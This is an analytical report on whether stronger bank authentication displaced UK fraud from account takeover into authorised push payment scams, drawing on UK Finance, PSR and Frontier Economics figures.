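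Switching from account takeover to authorised push payment (APP) scams is still a barrier for criminals who are bad at deceiving people by phone, but not for callers who already trick customers into revealing their passcodes. Those callers only have to ask for a transfer instead of a code, so the spread of passcode theft may have trained criminals for APP scams.

Displacement is also harder to detect online. A researcher who studies a new street light can count crimes on the next few streets, where offenders are most likely to go, but bank fraud has no equivalent nearby area to check. A blocked gang might set up a fake investment firm, show up in another country's statistics, or commit fraud that no victim reports. Researchers who find no displacement online may have looked in the wrong place, and a rise in some other fraud may have nothing to do with the people who were blocked.

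## What the British loss figures show year by year

If SCA pushed criminals from account takeover to APP scams, British losses from account takeover should have fallen soon after banks applied the rule, and losses from APP scams should have risen at about the same time. The rise should have been smaller than the fall, because in the model of the criminal's choice some blocked thieves give up and the others steal less per attempt.

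The table below covers the years for which UK Finance has comparable figures, taken from its 2026 annual report. The last row comes from The Paypers' summary of the first half of 2026. Remote banking fraud, the closest measure of bank account takeover, is part of the unauthorised total.

| Period | Unauthorised losses | Unauthorised cases | Remote banking losses | Remote banking cases | APP losses | APP cases |
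|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | 2,910,509 | £197.3m | 73,640 | £420.7m | 154,614 |
| 2021 | £730.4m | 2,912,467 | £199.5m | 88,450 | £583.2m | 195,996 |
| 2022 | £726.9m | 2,781,311 | £163.1m | 47,473 | £485.2m | 207,372 |
| 2023 | £708.7m | 2,729,807 | £151.7m | 37,412 | £459.7m | 232,427 |
| 2024 | £744.2m | 3,444,481 | £143.5m | 33,788 | £484.0m | 231,474 |
| 2025 | £703.4m | 3,814,128 | £104.4m | 37,646 | £576.4m | 248,070 |
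| First half of 2026 | £343.5m | 1.64 million | £56.2m | 21,905 | £316.0m | 138,345 |

Remote banking fraud is a better comparison for APP scams than total unauthorised fraud, because cards made up 85% of that total in 2025 and online card purchases came under SCA two years later than bank logins. The APP series begins only in 2020, after SCA had taken legal effect, so it can't show the trend before SCA.

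### Takeovers after the deadline

Annual losses from remote banking fraud stayed between £137.0 million and £156.1 million from 2016 to 2019. The FCA's adjustment period for online banking ended in March 2020. That year, losses rose by 31%, to £197.3 million, and cases rose by 68%. By 2021 there were twice as many cases as in 2019.

This is the opposite of what the displacement account predicts, since SCA has to cut takeovers before it can push thieves toward other kinds of fraud. The first lockdown moved more banking online, so losses might have risen further without SCA, but the loss figures can't confirm that. Some thieves were also getting past the check, since UK Finance reports that criminals trick customers into revealing passcodes for online banking as well as for cards.

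Half-yearly figures date the eventual fall more precisely:

| Half-year | Remote banking losses | APP losses |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | £79.7m | £188.1m |
| Second half of 2020 | £117.6m | £232.6m |
| First half of 2021 | £132.5m | £301.5m |
| Second half of 2021 | £67.0m | £281.8m |
| First half of 2022 | £78.9m | £241.9m |
| Second half of 2022 | £84.2m | £243.3m |
| First half of 2023 | £78.3m | £239.3m |
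| Second half of 2023 | £73.4m | £220.4m |

Remote banking fraud fell by half in the last six months of 2021, more than a year after the deadline, although the annual totals don't show a fall until 2022. APP losses fell by £19.7 million in the same six months and fell again in the next six.

The two columns moved in the same direction in six of the seven changes from one half-year to the next, whereas displacement should make them move in opposite directions. The exception was the first half of 2022, when takeovers rose and scams fell, the reverse of the claimed shift. Some of the changes are tiny, so the count of six is weak evidence, but the columns also moved together in the large swings of 2020 and 2021. Something seems to have driven both crimes at once. Lockdown is the obvious candidate. Another possible explanation is that the two crimes often begin with the same phone call, in which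 a gang can ask for either a passcode or a transfer.

### Online cards and the spring of 2022

APP losses peaked in the first half of 2021, before the March 2022 deadline for applying the checks to online card purchases. They stayed close to £240 million in each of the three half-years from January 2022, then fell again. Card firms and shops phased the checks in early, so some of the 2021 peak could be a response to them. But if it were, losses should have stayed high once the checks were complete, and in 2023 they were 21% below the peak.

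Another kind of fraud, card account takeover, did grow at the time displacement would predict. UK Finance recorded 22,570 cases in 2021, 65,377 in 2022 and 121,650 in 2023. Losses tripled from £15.4 million in 2021 to £47.4 million in 2023, while losses on remote purchases, the fraud that SCA on cards was meant to stop, fell by £52.0 million. If displacement caused the whole increase, about 62p of every pound cut from remote purchase fraud moved to card account takeover.

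Thieves had a reason to move to card account takeover, because a thief who has only a card number now fails the check, whereas one who controls the whole account may be able to have the codes sent to his own phone. UK Finance doesn't draw this connection, and the timing alone can't prove it. Cases also fell by a third between 2023 and 2025, so if thieves did move there, banks have since pushed some of them out. Still, the timing fits the date of a new control better than anything in the APP series does, and the connection would mean that stronger authentication moved some fraud *into* account takeover. Banks refund nearly all of these losses, so customers would have paid little of the cost.

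### How the base year changes the answer

The years from 2024 look most like displacement, because APP losses began to climb again while remote banking losses continued to fall. Dividing the change in APP losses by the fall in remote banking losses gives a simple measure of displacement. A result of 0.5 would mean that scam losses grew by 50p for every £1 fall in takeover losses.

| Years compared | Change in remote banking losses | Change in APP losses | Change in APP losses per £1 fall in remote banking |
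|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | −£45.6m | +£39.0m | +£0.86 |
| 2021 to 2023 | −£47.8m | −£123.5m | −£2.58 |
| 2020 to 2025 | −£92.9m | +£155.7m | +£1.68 |
| 2021 to 2025 | −£95.1m | −£6.8m | −£0.07 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −£58.7m | +£91.2m | +£1.55 |
| 2023 to 2025 | −£47.3m | +£116.7m | +£2.47 |

The apparent shift from takeovers to scams depends heavily on the starting year. From 2020 to 2023, scam losses rose by 86p for every pound that takeover losses fell. That looks like clear displacement, and it is more than twice the 38p that followed chip and PIN in its first year. From 2021 to 2023, however, scam losses fell by far more than takeover losses did. Extending the comparison to 2025 gives £1.68 when it starts in 2020 and slightly less than zero when it starts in 2021.

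No year in the table is a neutral baseline. By 2020, SCA already applied to online banking and the pandemic had begun. APP losses peaked in 2021, so almost any later year looks good by comparison. Losses in 2023 were the lowest since 2020, so measuring from that year makes later years look bad. A fair baseline would be an ordinary year before SCA, but there is none for APP scams.

Between 2021 and 2025, remote banking cases fell by 50,804 and APP cases rose by 52,074, almost one for one, but APP losses offset none of the fall in remote banking losses. The match in cases is probably a coincidence, since purchase scams, most of them small, account for more than the whole rise. For the match to reflect a shift between the two frauds, gangs that used to empty bank accounts would have had to switch to selling large numbers of nonexistent goods for small sums.

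Three of the four positive results are above £1, which is hard to explain by displacement alone. Between 2022 and 2025, takeover losses fell by £58.7 million and scam losses rose by £91.2 million. Even if criminals had replaced all the lost takeover money through scams, £32.5 million of the rise, or more than a third, would need another explanation. Displacement is even harder to reconcile with the largest increase in the series, when APP losses rose by £162.5 million between 2020 and 2021, because remote banking losses also rose slightly over that period instead of falling.

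In principle, the comparison should be with the takeovers that would have happened without the banks' controls, but nobody can observe that number, and the result depends heavily on it. If takeovers would have cost £250 million in 2025 without the controls, the controls prevented £145.6 million, and the £91.2 million rise in scams since 2022 would equal 63p for each pound prevented. But if takeovers would have fallen to £130 million anyway, because customers were giving up the websites that thieves knew how to get into, the controls prevented only £25.6 million, and displacement could explain little of the rise.

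Most of the fall in remote banking losses since 2021 came from internet banking, meaning access through a browser, where losses dropped from £158.3 million to £52.6 million. Telephone banking losses also fell, from £15.5 million to £7.9 million, while mobile app losses rose from £25.8 million to £43.9 million. UK Finance says a fall in internet banking fraud is to be expected as fewer people bank through a browser, so the move to apps may explain part of the fall. That move may also have improved security, since the registered phone can serve as one of the two authentication factors. If so, the fall is due partly to strong customer authentication (SCA) and partly to a change in habits that would have happened anyway.

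### The latest half-years

In the first half of 2026, APP losses and remote banking losses were both higher than a year earlier, and remote banking cases rose 38%.

Growth rates reported by The Paypers imply that APP losses were about £259 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves about £317 million of the annual total for the second half. Losses in the first half of 2026 were almost the same, at £316 million. So APP losses rose sharply between the first and second halves of 2025 and then levelled off. Cases followed the same pattern, rising from about 111,000 to 137,000 and then 138,000.

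Remote banking fraud follows a similar path, rising from about £49 million in the first half of 2025 to about £55.5 million in the second and £56.2 million in the first half of 2026. Takeovers fell and scams rose between the full years 2024 and 2025, as displacement predicts, but both rose within 2025.

No SCA deadline fell in 2025 that could explain the jump. Part of the increase may be older fraud, because investment scams can take years to come to light and UK Finance counts a loss only once a bank has confirmed the case.

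### Attempts that banks stopped

Losses measure only the criminals' successes. A thief who moves to another crime should also make fewer attempts at the old one, and here UK Finance has more to offer, because it publishes the value of the remote banking fraud that banks prevented. Adding this to the losses gives a rough total for what criminals tried to steal:

| Year | Prevented | Lost | Attempted | Share prevented |
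|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £268.9m | £150.7m | £419.6m | 64% |
| 2020 | £393.8m | £197.3m | £591.1m | 67% |
| 2021 | £365.5m | £199.5m | £565.0m | 65% |
| 2022 | £174.1m | £163.1m | £337.2m | 52% |
| 2023 | £218.1m | £151.7m | £369.8m | 59% |
| 2024 | £265.4m | £143.5m | £408.9m | 65% |
| 2025 | £240.2m | £104.4m | £344.6m | 70% |

The value of attempts fell by £227.8 million in 2022, or 40%. If the criminals behind them had switched to scams, APP losses should have risen that year, but they fell by £98.0 million. Some of the gangs may have stopped targeting British banks, or at least stopped committing the crimes that UK Finance counts.

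Attempted remote banking fraud hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, going from £337.2 million to £344.6 million, while scams grew by £91.2 million. Losses from remote banking fraud fell because banks stopped 70% of the attempted value in 2025, up from 52% in 2022. These figures make it unlikely that thieves abandoned takeovers for scams, although some may have run scams alongside them.

The attempted total also has weaknesses. A thief who fails at the login may never enter an amount, leaving the bank no sum to record. Better logins would then shrink the prevented figure as well as the losses, so part of the 2022 fall could be an effect of SCA, though two years late. If a thief tries the same account three times, the total may also include all three attempts.

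The same calculation isn't possible for APP scams, because the annual report gives prevented amounts for cards, cheques and remote banking but not for scams. The nearest figure comes from the Banking Protocol, under which branch staff call the police when a customer seems to be falling for a scam. It stopped £58.8 million in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, but customers made only about 1% of that year's APP payments in branches.

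A rise in scam attempts might not appear in the losses at all. BioCatch's count of scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025, while APP losses across the industry rose by 19% and cases by 7%. If both counts are right, banks or their customers stopped most of the extra attempts, and criminals turned to scams faster than the loss figures suggest. But BioCatch does not explain how it defines an attempt.

### Revisions that change the pattern

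UK Finance may restate its figures when members send corrections or new information, and its revisions to the 2024 figures were large enough to change the result of this test. UK Finance (2025) first reported that APP losses fell by 2% in 2024, to £450.7 million, and that cases fell by 20%, to under 186,000. It called this the lowest number of cases since 2020 and credited investment in technology and better public awareness. The 2026 report gives 2024 losses of £484.0 million, 5% higher than in 2023, and 231,474 cases, almost unchanged from 2023.

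The remote banking figure for 2024 moved twice. The first release had it falling by 7%, which implies about £141 million. The two halves of 2024 in the UK Finance report of October 2025 add up to £175.3 million. The 2026 annual report has £143.5 million. Anyone who compared 2023 with 2024 would have found a different pattern at each stage:

| Published | Remote banking losses, 2023 to 2024 | APP losses, 2023 to 2024 | Apparent pattern |
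|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Down 7% | Down 2% | Both crimes fell |
| October 2025 | Up 16% | Up 5% | Both crimes rose |
| 2026 | Down 5% | Up 5% | Takeovers fell and scams rose |

Only the latest version of the figures looks like displacement. Most of the problem was in the mobile banking figures. The October 2025 report gave 41,746 remote banking cases for the first half of 2025 alone, more than the 37,646 that UK Finance now gives for the whole year. The figures for 2025 and 2026 may change too, and the 2026 half-year figures are the newest.

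### What UK Finance counts

Each case is one defrauded account or card, however many victims or criminals were involved. Someone who loses money from two cards counts as two cases, while a romance scam with ten payments from the same account counts as one. Case counts are therefore a poor measure of how many criminals have changed their methods. The loss figures are also not adjusted for inflation. Scam losses in 2021 and 2025 were nearly equal in cash terms, so they were rather lower in real terms in 2025.

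The loss totals are gross: they include money that banks later recovered or refunded, so they measure how much criminals took but overstate what victims lost. APP scams took £583.2 million in 2021, of which banks returned £257.7 million, leaving victims with losses of £325.5 million. In 2025, banks returned £354.3 million of the £576.4 million taken, leaving losses of £222.1 million. Scammers therefore took almost as much as in 2021, but victims lost about a third less. According to LBC, the share that victims got back rose again in the first half of 2026, to 65%. A claim that losses moved onto account holders is therefore unclear unless it specifies gross or net losses.

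The figures are also incomplete because they come from UK Finance's members, and the contributors to the 2026 report do not include Revolut, one of the largest app-based payment firms in Britain. If a gang switched from robbing customers of a contributing bank to robbing customers of a non-contributing firm, the losses would drop out of the series and fraud would seem to have fallen.

The regulator's figures don't fill these gaps. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) covers only Faster Payments made before 7 October 2024, in cases that firms closed in 2024. It stops there because reimbursement became compulsory on that date, and the later quarterly updates are a different series.

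### What a sound estimate would need

UK Finance has credited SCA with part of the fall in fraud, but this is a judgement about causes, not a statistical estimate. In PYMNTS's *Strong Customer Authentication Drives 4% Decline in UK Fraud Losses* (2024), which covers the 2023 figures, UK Finance claims only that SCA helped to reduce losses on remote card purchases, which is narrower than the headline. Total losses fell by £43.7 million that year, including a £25.5 million fall in APP scams, which SCA does not check for. The EBA also relies on a before-and-after comparison when it credits SCA with the fall in card fraud rates described earlier.

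A better method would use the fact that banks adopted SCA at different times. Suppose Bank A applies it in September 2019 and Bank B in March 2020. In the months between, Bank B's customers show what would have happened at Bank A without the rule. The numbers here are invented:

| Losses per 1,000 customers | Bank A before | Bank A after | Bank B before | Bank B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | £80 | £40 | £80 | £75 |
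| APP scams | £100 | £130 | £100 | £120 |

Takeover losses fell by £40 at Bank A and £5 at Bank B, so the estimated effect of SCA is a fall of £35. Scam losses rose by £30 at Bank A and £20 at Bank B, so SCA accounts for £10 of the rise. Dividing £10 by £35 gives displacement of about 29p in the pound. A before-and-after comparison of Bank A alone would have given 75p. Comparing the banks removes the effect of anything that affects both alike, including lockdown, faster payments and fake adverts, which isn't possible with national totals.

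Measuring the effect of the checks bank by bank would require data that UK Finance doesn't publish. Its members submit their own figures, but its reports contain only industry totals. A researcher would also need the month in which each bank turned the checks on, authorised push payment (APP) records from before September 2019 that use the same definitions, and the dates on which each scam happened and the bank closed the case.

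Even then, the comparison would probably understate displacement. A gang that can't get into accounts at Bank A can phone customers of any bank, including Bank B, whose scam losses then rise because of a rule Bank B hasn't yet applied. If half the extra scams land at Bank B, the calculation subtracts them as part of the general trend. Blocked thieves may also start breaking into accounts at Bank B, which would make SCA seem to reduce takeovers more than it does nationally. Both errors lower the estimate of displacement, and they are larger when criminals can switch more easily from one bank's customers to another's.

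## What happened when banks acted against the scams themselves

Since 2020, British banks have also put controls on the payments that scam victims make. They check the payee's name, show warnings, refund many victims and sometimes hold a transfer while they investigate. If criminals change tactics whenever a control blocks them, these measures should have pushed them towards other scams, or towards payments the new controls don't cover.

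### Eight kinds of scam

UK Finance sorts APP scams into eight types. Four are malicious redirection, where a criminal diverts money the victim meant for someone else. In an invoice or mandate scam, the criminal poses as a supplier or solicitor whose bank details have changed. In a CEO scam, the criminal poses as the victim's boss. The other two types cover criminals who impersonate the police or bank staff, and those who impersonate anyone else, such as a tax office or a phone company.

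The other four are purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams. These are malicious payee scams, where the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay. In an advance fee scam, the victim pays a charge to release a larger sum, such as an inheritance, or pays a deposit on a car or holiday let that doesn't exist.

| Losses by scam type | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
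| Invoice and mandate | £68.8m | £56.7m | £50.3m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| CEO | £4.8m | £12.7m | £11.6m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £90.9m | £137.3m | £78.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £57.3m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| All malicious redirection | £220.3m | £284.2m | £198.1m | £160.1m | £139.3m |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £64.1m | £85.9m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
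| Investment | £109.4m | £171.7m | £107.8m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Romance | £17.8m | £30.9m | £36.5m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £32.1m | £31.3m | £35.3m | £58.4m |
| All malicious payee | £200.5m | £298.8m | £261.5m | £323.9m | £437.2m |

Malicious redirection fell from 52% of APP losses in 2020 to 24% in 2025. Malicious payee losses rose 35% in 2025, and all four types of malicious payee scam reached their highest level since the series began.

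A name check helps only if the name on the receiving account contradicts what the payer believes. It can stop a house buyer who thinks she is paying her solicitor, but not a man buying a van that doesn't exist. A general warning about scams doesn't help him much either, since he has no reason to think it applies to this seller. UK Finance says investment scams often start with small payments that the bank's software doesn't flag as unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to spot.

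The losses for 2021 fit this explanation fairly well. The largest banks, which handle about 90% of transfers, introduced name checks from 2020, according to Frontier Economics. In 2021, losses to invoice scams fell 18%, while losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff rose 51%. Unlike a scammer who has only emailed an invoice, a caller can explain away a name that doesn't match. Lockdown probably helped the callers too, since more people were at home and banking remotely.

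Impersonation of police and bank staff fell by 60% between 2021 and 2025. Name checks don't explain this well, because most of the market already had them in 2021. UK Finance credits advertising campaigns and warnings during payment, which taught customers how banks behave. The evidence for this is mostly the timing, but the explanation is plausible. A customer who has read that banks never ask people to move money to a "safe account" has reason to doubt a caller who asks for that. Customers have no similar rule for spotting a dishonest van seller, who behaves just like an honest one until the van fails to arrive.

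Cases of police and bank impersonation fell by 80% over those four years, but the average loss per case roughly doubled, from about £4,700 to £9,200. Warnings may have stopped the less convincing impersonators, or criminals may have focused on richer victims.

Loss figures don't settle whether the criminals who gave up redirection became fake sellers and investment advisers, because the result depends on the starting year as much as it did for account takeover. Between 2021 and 2025, redirection losses fell by £144.9 million and malicious payee losses rose by £138.4 million, or 96p for every pound, which would suggest almost complete displacement. Measured from 2020, malicious payee losses rose by £2.92 for every pound that redirection losses fell, far more than displaced criminals could explain. Between 2021 and 2023, both kinds of losses fell.

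Investment scams distort the comparison further, because some of the losses counted in 2025 left victims' accounts in 2023 or earlier. Excluding investment scams, malicious payee losses rose by £88.6 million from 2021 to 2025, or 61p for each pound that redirection losses fell. That is an upper limit on how much fraud moved from redirection to malicious payee scams, if 2021 is a fair starting point and redirection losses would otherwise have stayed at their 2021 level. Neither is certain, and someone who can imitate a bank's fraud department on the phone wouldn't necessarily post fake adverts for holiday lets.

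### Making the banks pay

The reimbursement rule of October 2024 is a clearer test because it took effect on a single day and regulators had already collected scam figures. Criminals keep the money whether or not the victim is refunded, so the rule was meant to reduce scams by giving both the sending and receiving banks a reason to stop them.

Frontier Economics collected monthly figures from 23 payment firms for April 2023 to September 2025. Its estimate of the trend uses 19 of them, which carry 95% of Faster Payments, scaled up to the whole market. The consultants made three choices that affect the answer:

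- They dated each scam by the day the victim paid.
- They counted only losses that victims reported within six months of paying, so that recent scams, which had had less time to come to light, could be compared with older ones. In 2023 this captured 80% of the reported value.
- They took April to December 2023 as the period before the policy and left out January to September 2024, when firms already knew the final rule and may have started acting on it.

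On this basis, losses to APP scams over Faster Payments were about 21% lower after the rule, a drop of £73 million a year. They fell further relative to the value of all Faster Payments, from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent, because people were sending more money. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly through small purchase and advance fee scams.

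The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group and the 21% is a before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the comparisons made for SCA. Frontier Economics thinks it understates the effect, because online payments and AI tools would probably have made scams grow. It could also overstate the effect, because APP losses in the UK Finance series had fallen for two years running before 2024 and might have kept falling without the rule.

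Another difficulty is that scam losses peak every summer, and the earlier period includes all four months from June to September. The later period includes only June, because it ended in June 2025, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a set of slides that gives the same 21%. The main report describes its estimate as covering the rule's first year, but the consultants gathered their data in December 2025, when scams from that July had not yet had six months to come to light. They adjusted statistically for the summer peak, so the estimate depends on earlier summers being a good guide.

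The best evidence that the rule itself mattered comes from comparing firms. Before the policy, the firms whose customers' accounts received the most scam money, relative to their size, took in 25 to 40 times as much as those that received the least. Most of these firms had never had to pay for that money, and now they owed half of every reimbursable loss. Frontier Economics compared the five highest and five lowest firms in each direction:

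| Change in the scam rate after the rule | Five firms with the highest earlier rates | Five firms with the lowest earlier rates |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Down 52% to 94% | No fall, or a fall of up to 23% |
| Scam money sent | Down 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

We would expect this if the threat of losses drove the change, but part of it could also be chance. Suppose a firm normally receives £200 of scam money per £1 million, but in 2023 one gang opened a batch of accounts there and pushed the figure to £400. When the gang left, the firm would record a 50% fall without having done anything. A fall of 94% is harder to explain by chance. Some of the firms with the highest rates were also young and would probably have improved their controls anyway.

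Interviews suggest that the rule played a role, though firms differed on how much. One firm outside the old voluntary code told the consultants that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment". It added new detection models, warning screens and a system for holding risky payments, and said its losses came in about 50% below forecast. A firm that had signed the code, and was already refunding many victims, said the rule sped up some of its work but did not change its direction. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* attributes the whole fall to mandatory reimbursement, whereas Frontier Economics says only that the rule drove it "at least partially".

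The evaluation found no sign that refunds made scams worse by making customers careless. Most customers were unlikely to take more risks because of the rule, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of it.

### Why another count went up

The evaluation appeared less than a month after UK Finance reported that APP losses had risen 19% in 2025. On Faster Payments alone, UK Finance's figures show that scam losses rose 21%, from £380.2 million in 2023 to £460.9 million in 2025. The consultants found a 21% fall on the same network over a similar period.

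UK Finance and the PSR both say this is because the two counts date scams differently. UK Finance records a loss when the bank closes the claim. Suppose Martin puts £20,000 into a fake investment fund in March 2024. He receives convincing statements until September 2025, when he tries to take his money out, and his bank closes the claim in October. UK Finance counts the £20,000 in 2025, a year after the rule began. Counted by payment date, the loss would fall before the rule, but the evaluation's trend leaves it out altogether because Martin reported it 18 months after paying.

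Refundee, a firm that represents scam victims, gave the consultants data on 594 investment fraud cases in which the delay averaged roughly eighteen months. Its clients may be slower than most victims, but the figures suggest that much of the 2025 total could date from earlier years.

Investment scams accounted for £113.7 million of the £116.7 million rise in total APP losses in UK Finance's series from 2023 to 2025. When Frontier Economics rearranged its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, its figures broadly agreed with UK Finance's.

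So the reconciliation holds for scams that victims notice quickly, but it doesn't show what happened to the slow ones. The consultants suggest that slow scams fell just as much, which would raise the annual saving from £73 million to £91 million. They reason that slow scams tend to be larger, so banks have at least as much to gain from stopping them. But banks also find these scams the hardest to recognise. And if criminals responded to the rule by moving into frauds that take a year to come to light, the six-month limit would make that shift look like a fall in scams.

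Another doubt is that some of the jump in APP losses in the second half of 2025 may have come from new scams, and much of it happened too late for the evaluation to measure.

### What rose outside the rule

Losses grew on payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that APP scam payments sent abroad from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after being fairly stable since 2020. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, an estimate scaled up from 13 firms.

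Criminals don't refund victims, so they have no reason of their own to prefer payments that banks don't have to refund. They would switch to those payments only if banks guarded the ones they do have to refund more closely, and it isn't obvious that banks did. The evaluation found that banks aimed much of their extra friction at crypto and international payments, which they considered risky, even though they would not have had to refund them. Most of the people the consultants interviewed still believed that criminals had moved at least some of their activity to other payment routes.

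The timing of the increases doesn't fit the displacement account well. Crypto losses had been growing since the second quarter of 2023, more than a year before the rule began and before the PSR had settled its final terms. According to UK Finance, international APP losses across all accounts nearly doubled in 2024, from £25.9 million to £49.9 million, although the rule was in force for less than three months of that year. Firms that tightened their controls before the rule began could have pushed criminals abroad early, but something unrelated to the rule could also have done so.

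How much of the £73 million saving these increases cancelled depends on how much of each rise the rule caused and how much was counted twice. Many firms include crypto payments in their ordinary scam figures, so the £73 million fall is already net of some of the growth in crypto. If the data include all £94 million of that growth, other domestic scams must have fallen by £167 million to leave a net fall of £73 million. The table shows the possibilities, treating the annual figures as if they covered the same scams and dates, which they only roughly do.

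| Assumption | Fall in the scams the rule pushed down | Rise blamed on the rule | Offset per £1 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule caused neither rise | £73m | £0 | 0p | −£73m |
| It caused the international rise only | £73m | £39m | 53p | −£34m |
| It caused both rises, and the data include all the crypto growth | £167m | £133m | 80p | −£34m |
| It caused both rises, and the data include none of the crypto growth | £73m | £133m | £1.82 | +£60m |

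The last row is the least likely, since the consultants say much of the crypto growth is in their figures. Even without it, the offset could be anywhere between nothing and 80p. Frontier Economics declines to give a displaced share because it can't separate the rule's effect from the growth of crypto, of payments generally and of AI-assisted fraud. Some firms said their investment against APP scams helped them catch other frauds, which would be diffusion of benefits, while others said it took staff and money away from that work.

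The uncertainty is large enough to change whether the rule was worth its cost. The rule costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration, so a saving of £73 million leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If the saving also includes the £18 million assumed for slow scams, and the rule caused the whole £39 million international rise, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The consultants still think the rule was probably worth it, because they expect scams would otherwise have grown. The PSR, which commissioned the study, concluded that its policy was delivering but that "criminals are adapting". Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on next steps for December 2026.

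### Holding a payment

The third kind of control is delay. Under *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, instead of the usual limit of the end of the next business day. According to Frontier Economics, the government wanted to give banks time to investigate, especially in complex cases, without disrupting ordinary payments.

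Delaying a payment is valuable because little of the money comes back once it has left. In the rule's first year, banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims from the receiving side.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the new power to hold payments for longer. It came into force on 30 October 2024, 23 days after the reimbursement rule, and the evaluation excluded it from its scope. Any scams that longer holds prevented are therefore counted in the 21% fall and cannot be separated out. The firm whose losses were half its forecast had introduced holds, but it introduced several other controls at the same time.

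The pattern of scams gives some idea of when a hold should work, though there is no direct measurement. Suppose a bank delays Martin's £2,000 payment for four business days. If he was sending it to a "safe account", he may ring the number on his card, find that his bank never called him, and cancel. If he was paying the man with the van, nothing he sees in those four days conflicts with the advert, so he still wants to pay on the fifth.

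A rough calculation shows how little waiting can do on its own against a slow scam. If a scam is equally likely to come to light on any day, and takes an average of T days to do so, the chance that it comes to light during a hold of d days is:

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−d/T)

Four business days can span six calendar days. If a purchase scam takes ten days on average to come to light (an invented figure), there is a 45% chance that it does so during a six-day hold. For an investment scam that takes 18 months, the chance is about 1%. Even that is probably too high, since victims of investment fraud tend to find out when they ask for their money back, which few do in the first week. Doubling the hold would raise the chance to about 2%.

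Romance scams come close to a natural test of whether time to think stops a scam. UK Finance counted an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, the most of any type, up from 5.7 in 2020. Victims had time to reconsider between payments but kept paying, because the only person telling them about the relationship was the criminal. The average payment also fell, from about £1,350 to £640, so a hold on a single payment now protects less money. Time alone wasn't enough for the victims who kept paying, but it may well have saved others, since the figures leave out people who became suspicious before paying anything, and those who stopped after one payment pull the average down.

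However, repeated payments give the bank repeated chances to step in. If staff stop the third of ten payments and persuade the victim that it is a scam, they save the other seven as well. Persuading the victim is the hard part. Firms told Frontier Economics that in high-risk cases specialist teams often had to talk to the customer directly and help them reconsider the payment, which the industry calls "breaking the spell". Holding the payment gives the victim time to hear from someone other than the criminal.

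The Banking Protocol, under which branch staff call the police, also combines a delay with outside information. UK Finance describes a case in which two vulnerable customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters. They returned to their branch because the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van, wanted another £15,000. A member of staff raised the alarm, and officers stopped the van and arrested two people. The customers had already had time to reconsider between the two demands but came to the bank anyway, and the outcome changed only when the bank employee and the police intervened.

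The scheme's £58.8 million for 2025 is about £4,900 per emergency call. The total is money that customers were about to hand over, and some of them may have paid later by another route. Criminals can also steer victims away from branches. APP payments made in branches fell from 8,968 in 2020 to 5,289 in 2025, while those made through mobile apps rose from 116,157 to 410,417. Most of that change must reflect how people now bank, but it means branch staff see fewer of the victims they could help.

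A pause might work even without new information. Fake bank callers depend on panic, and a customer who has calmed down may remember that banks don't ask people to move their savings. This is a good argument for holding payments in scams that rely on urgency, but a weaker one for investment and romance scams, where the victim has usually had weeks to think before the first large payment. No published British figures compare holds that include a conversation with holds that don't, so the size of the calming effect is unknown.

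Holds also delay honest payments. The PSR forecast that extra friction and delay under the reimbursement rule would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. The evaluation didn't measure that cost, though it found no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less.

During a hold, the bank may learn something the customer can't. While Martin waits for his van, another buyer may report the same seller, or the receiving bank may notice that a new account has taken £2,000 from each of six strangers. This helps only if the receiving bank tells Martin's bank before the hold ends. Firms told Frontier Economics that they still struggle to share data in real time, that smaller firms doubt they would recover the cost, and that efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

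## Evidence from countries with and without such rules

British banks all came under SCA at about the same time, so British figures can't show how scams would have grown without it. Other countries provide a rough comparison. If SCA pushed criminals into scams, scams should also have grown in the rest of Europe, which adopted the same rule, and should have grown more slowly in countries that didn't.

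### Transfer fraud in the European Economic Area

The EBA and ECB published a joint report in December 2025 with half-yearly data on payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, for 2022 to 2024. The EBA puts the fraud for 2024 at €4.2 billion, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. The total had been €3.5 billion a year earlier and €3.4 billion the year before that.

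Most of the 2024 increase in payment fraud came from bank transfers. Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA* reports a total rise of €602 million, with transfer fraud up 24% to €2.5 billion, an increase of about €480 million. Card fraud grew 4% to €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. The EBA's announcement puts transfer fraud lower, at €2.2 billion, and card fraud growth much higher, at 29%. Its figures are for losses, which may leave out money that banks recovered, so the growth of card fraud depends on the measure.

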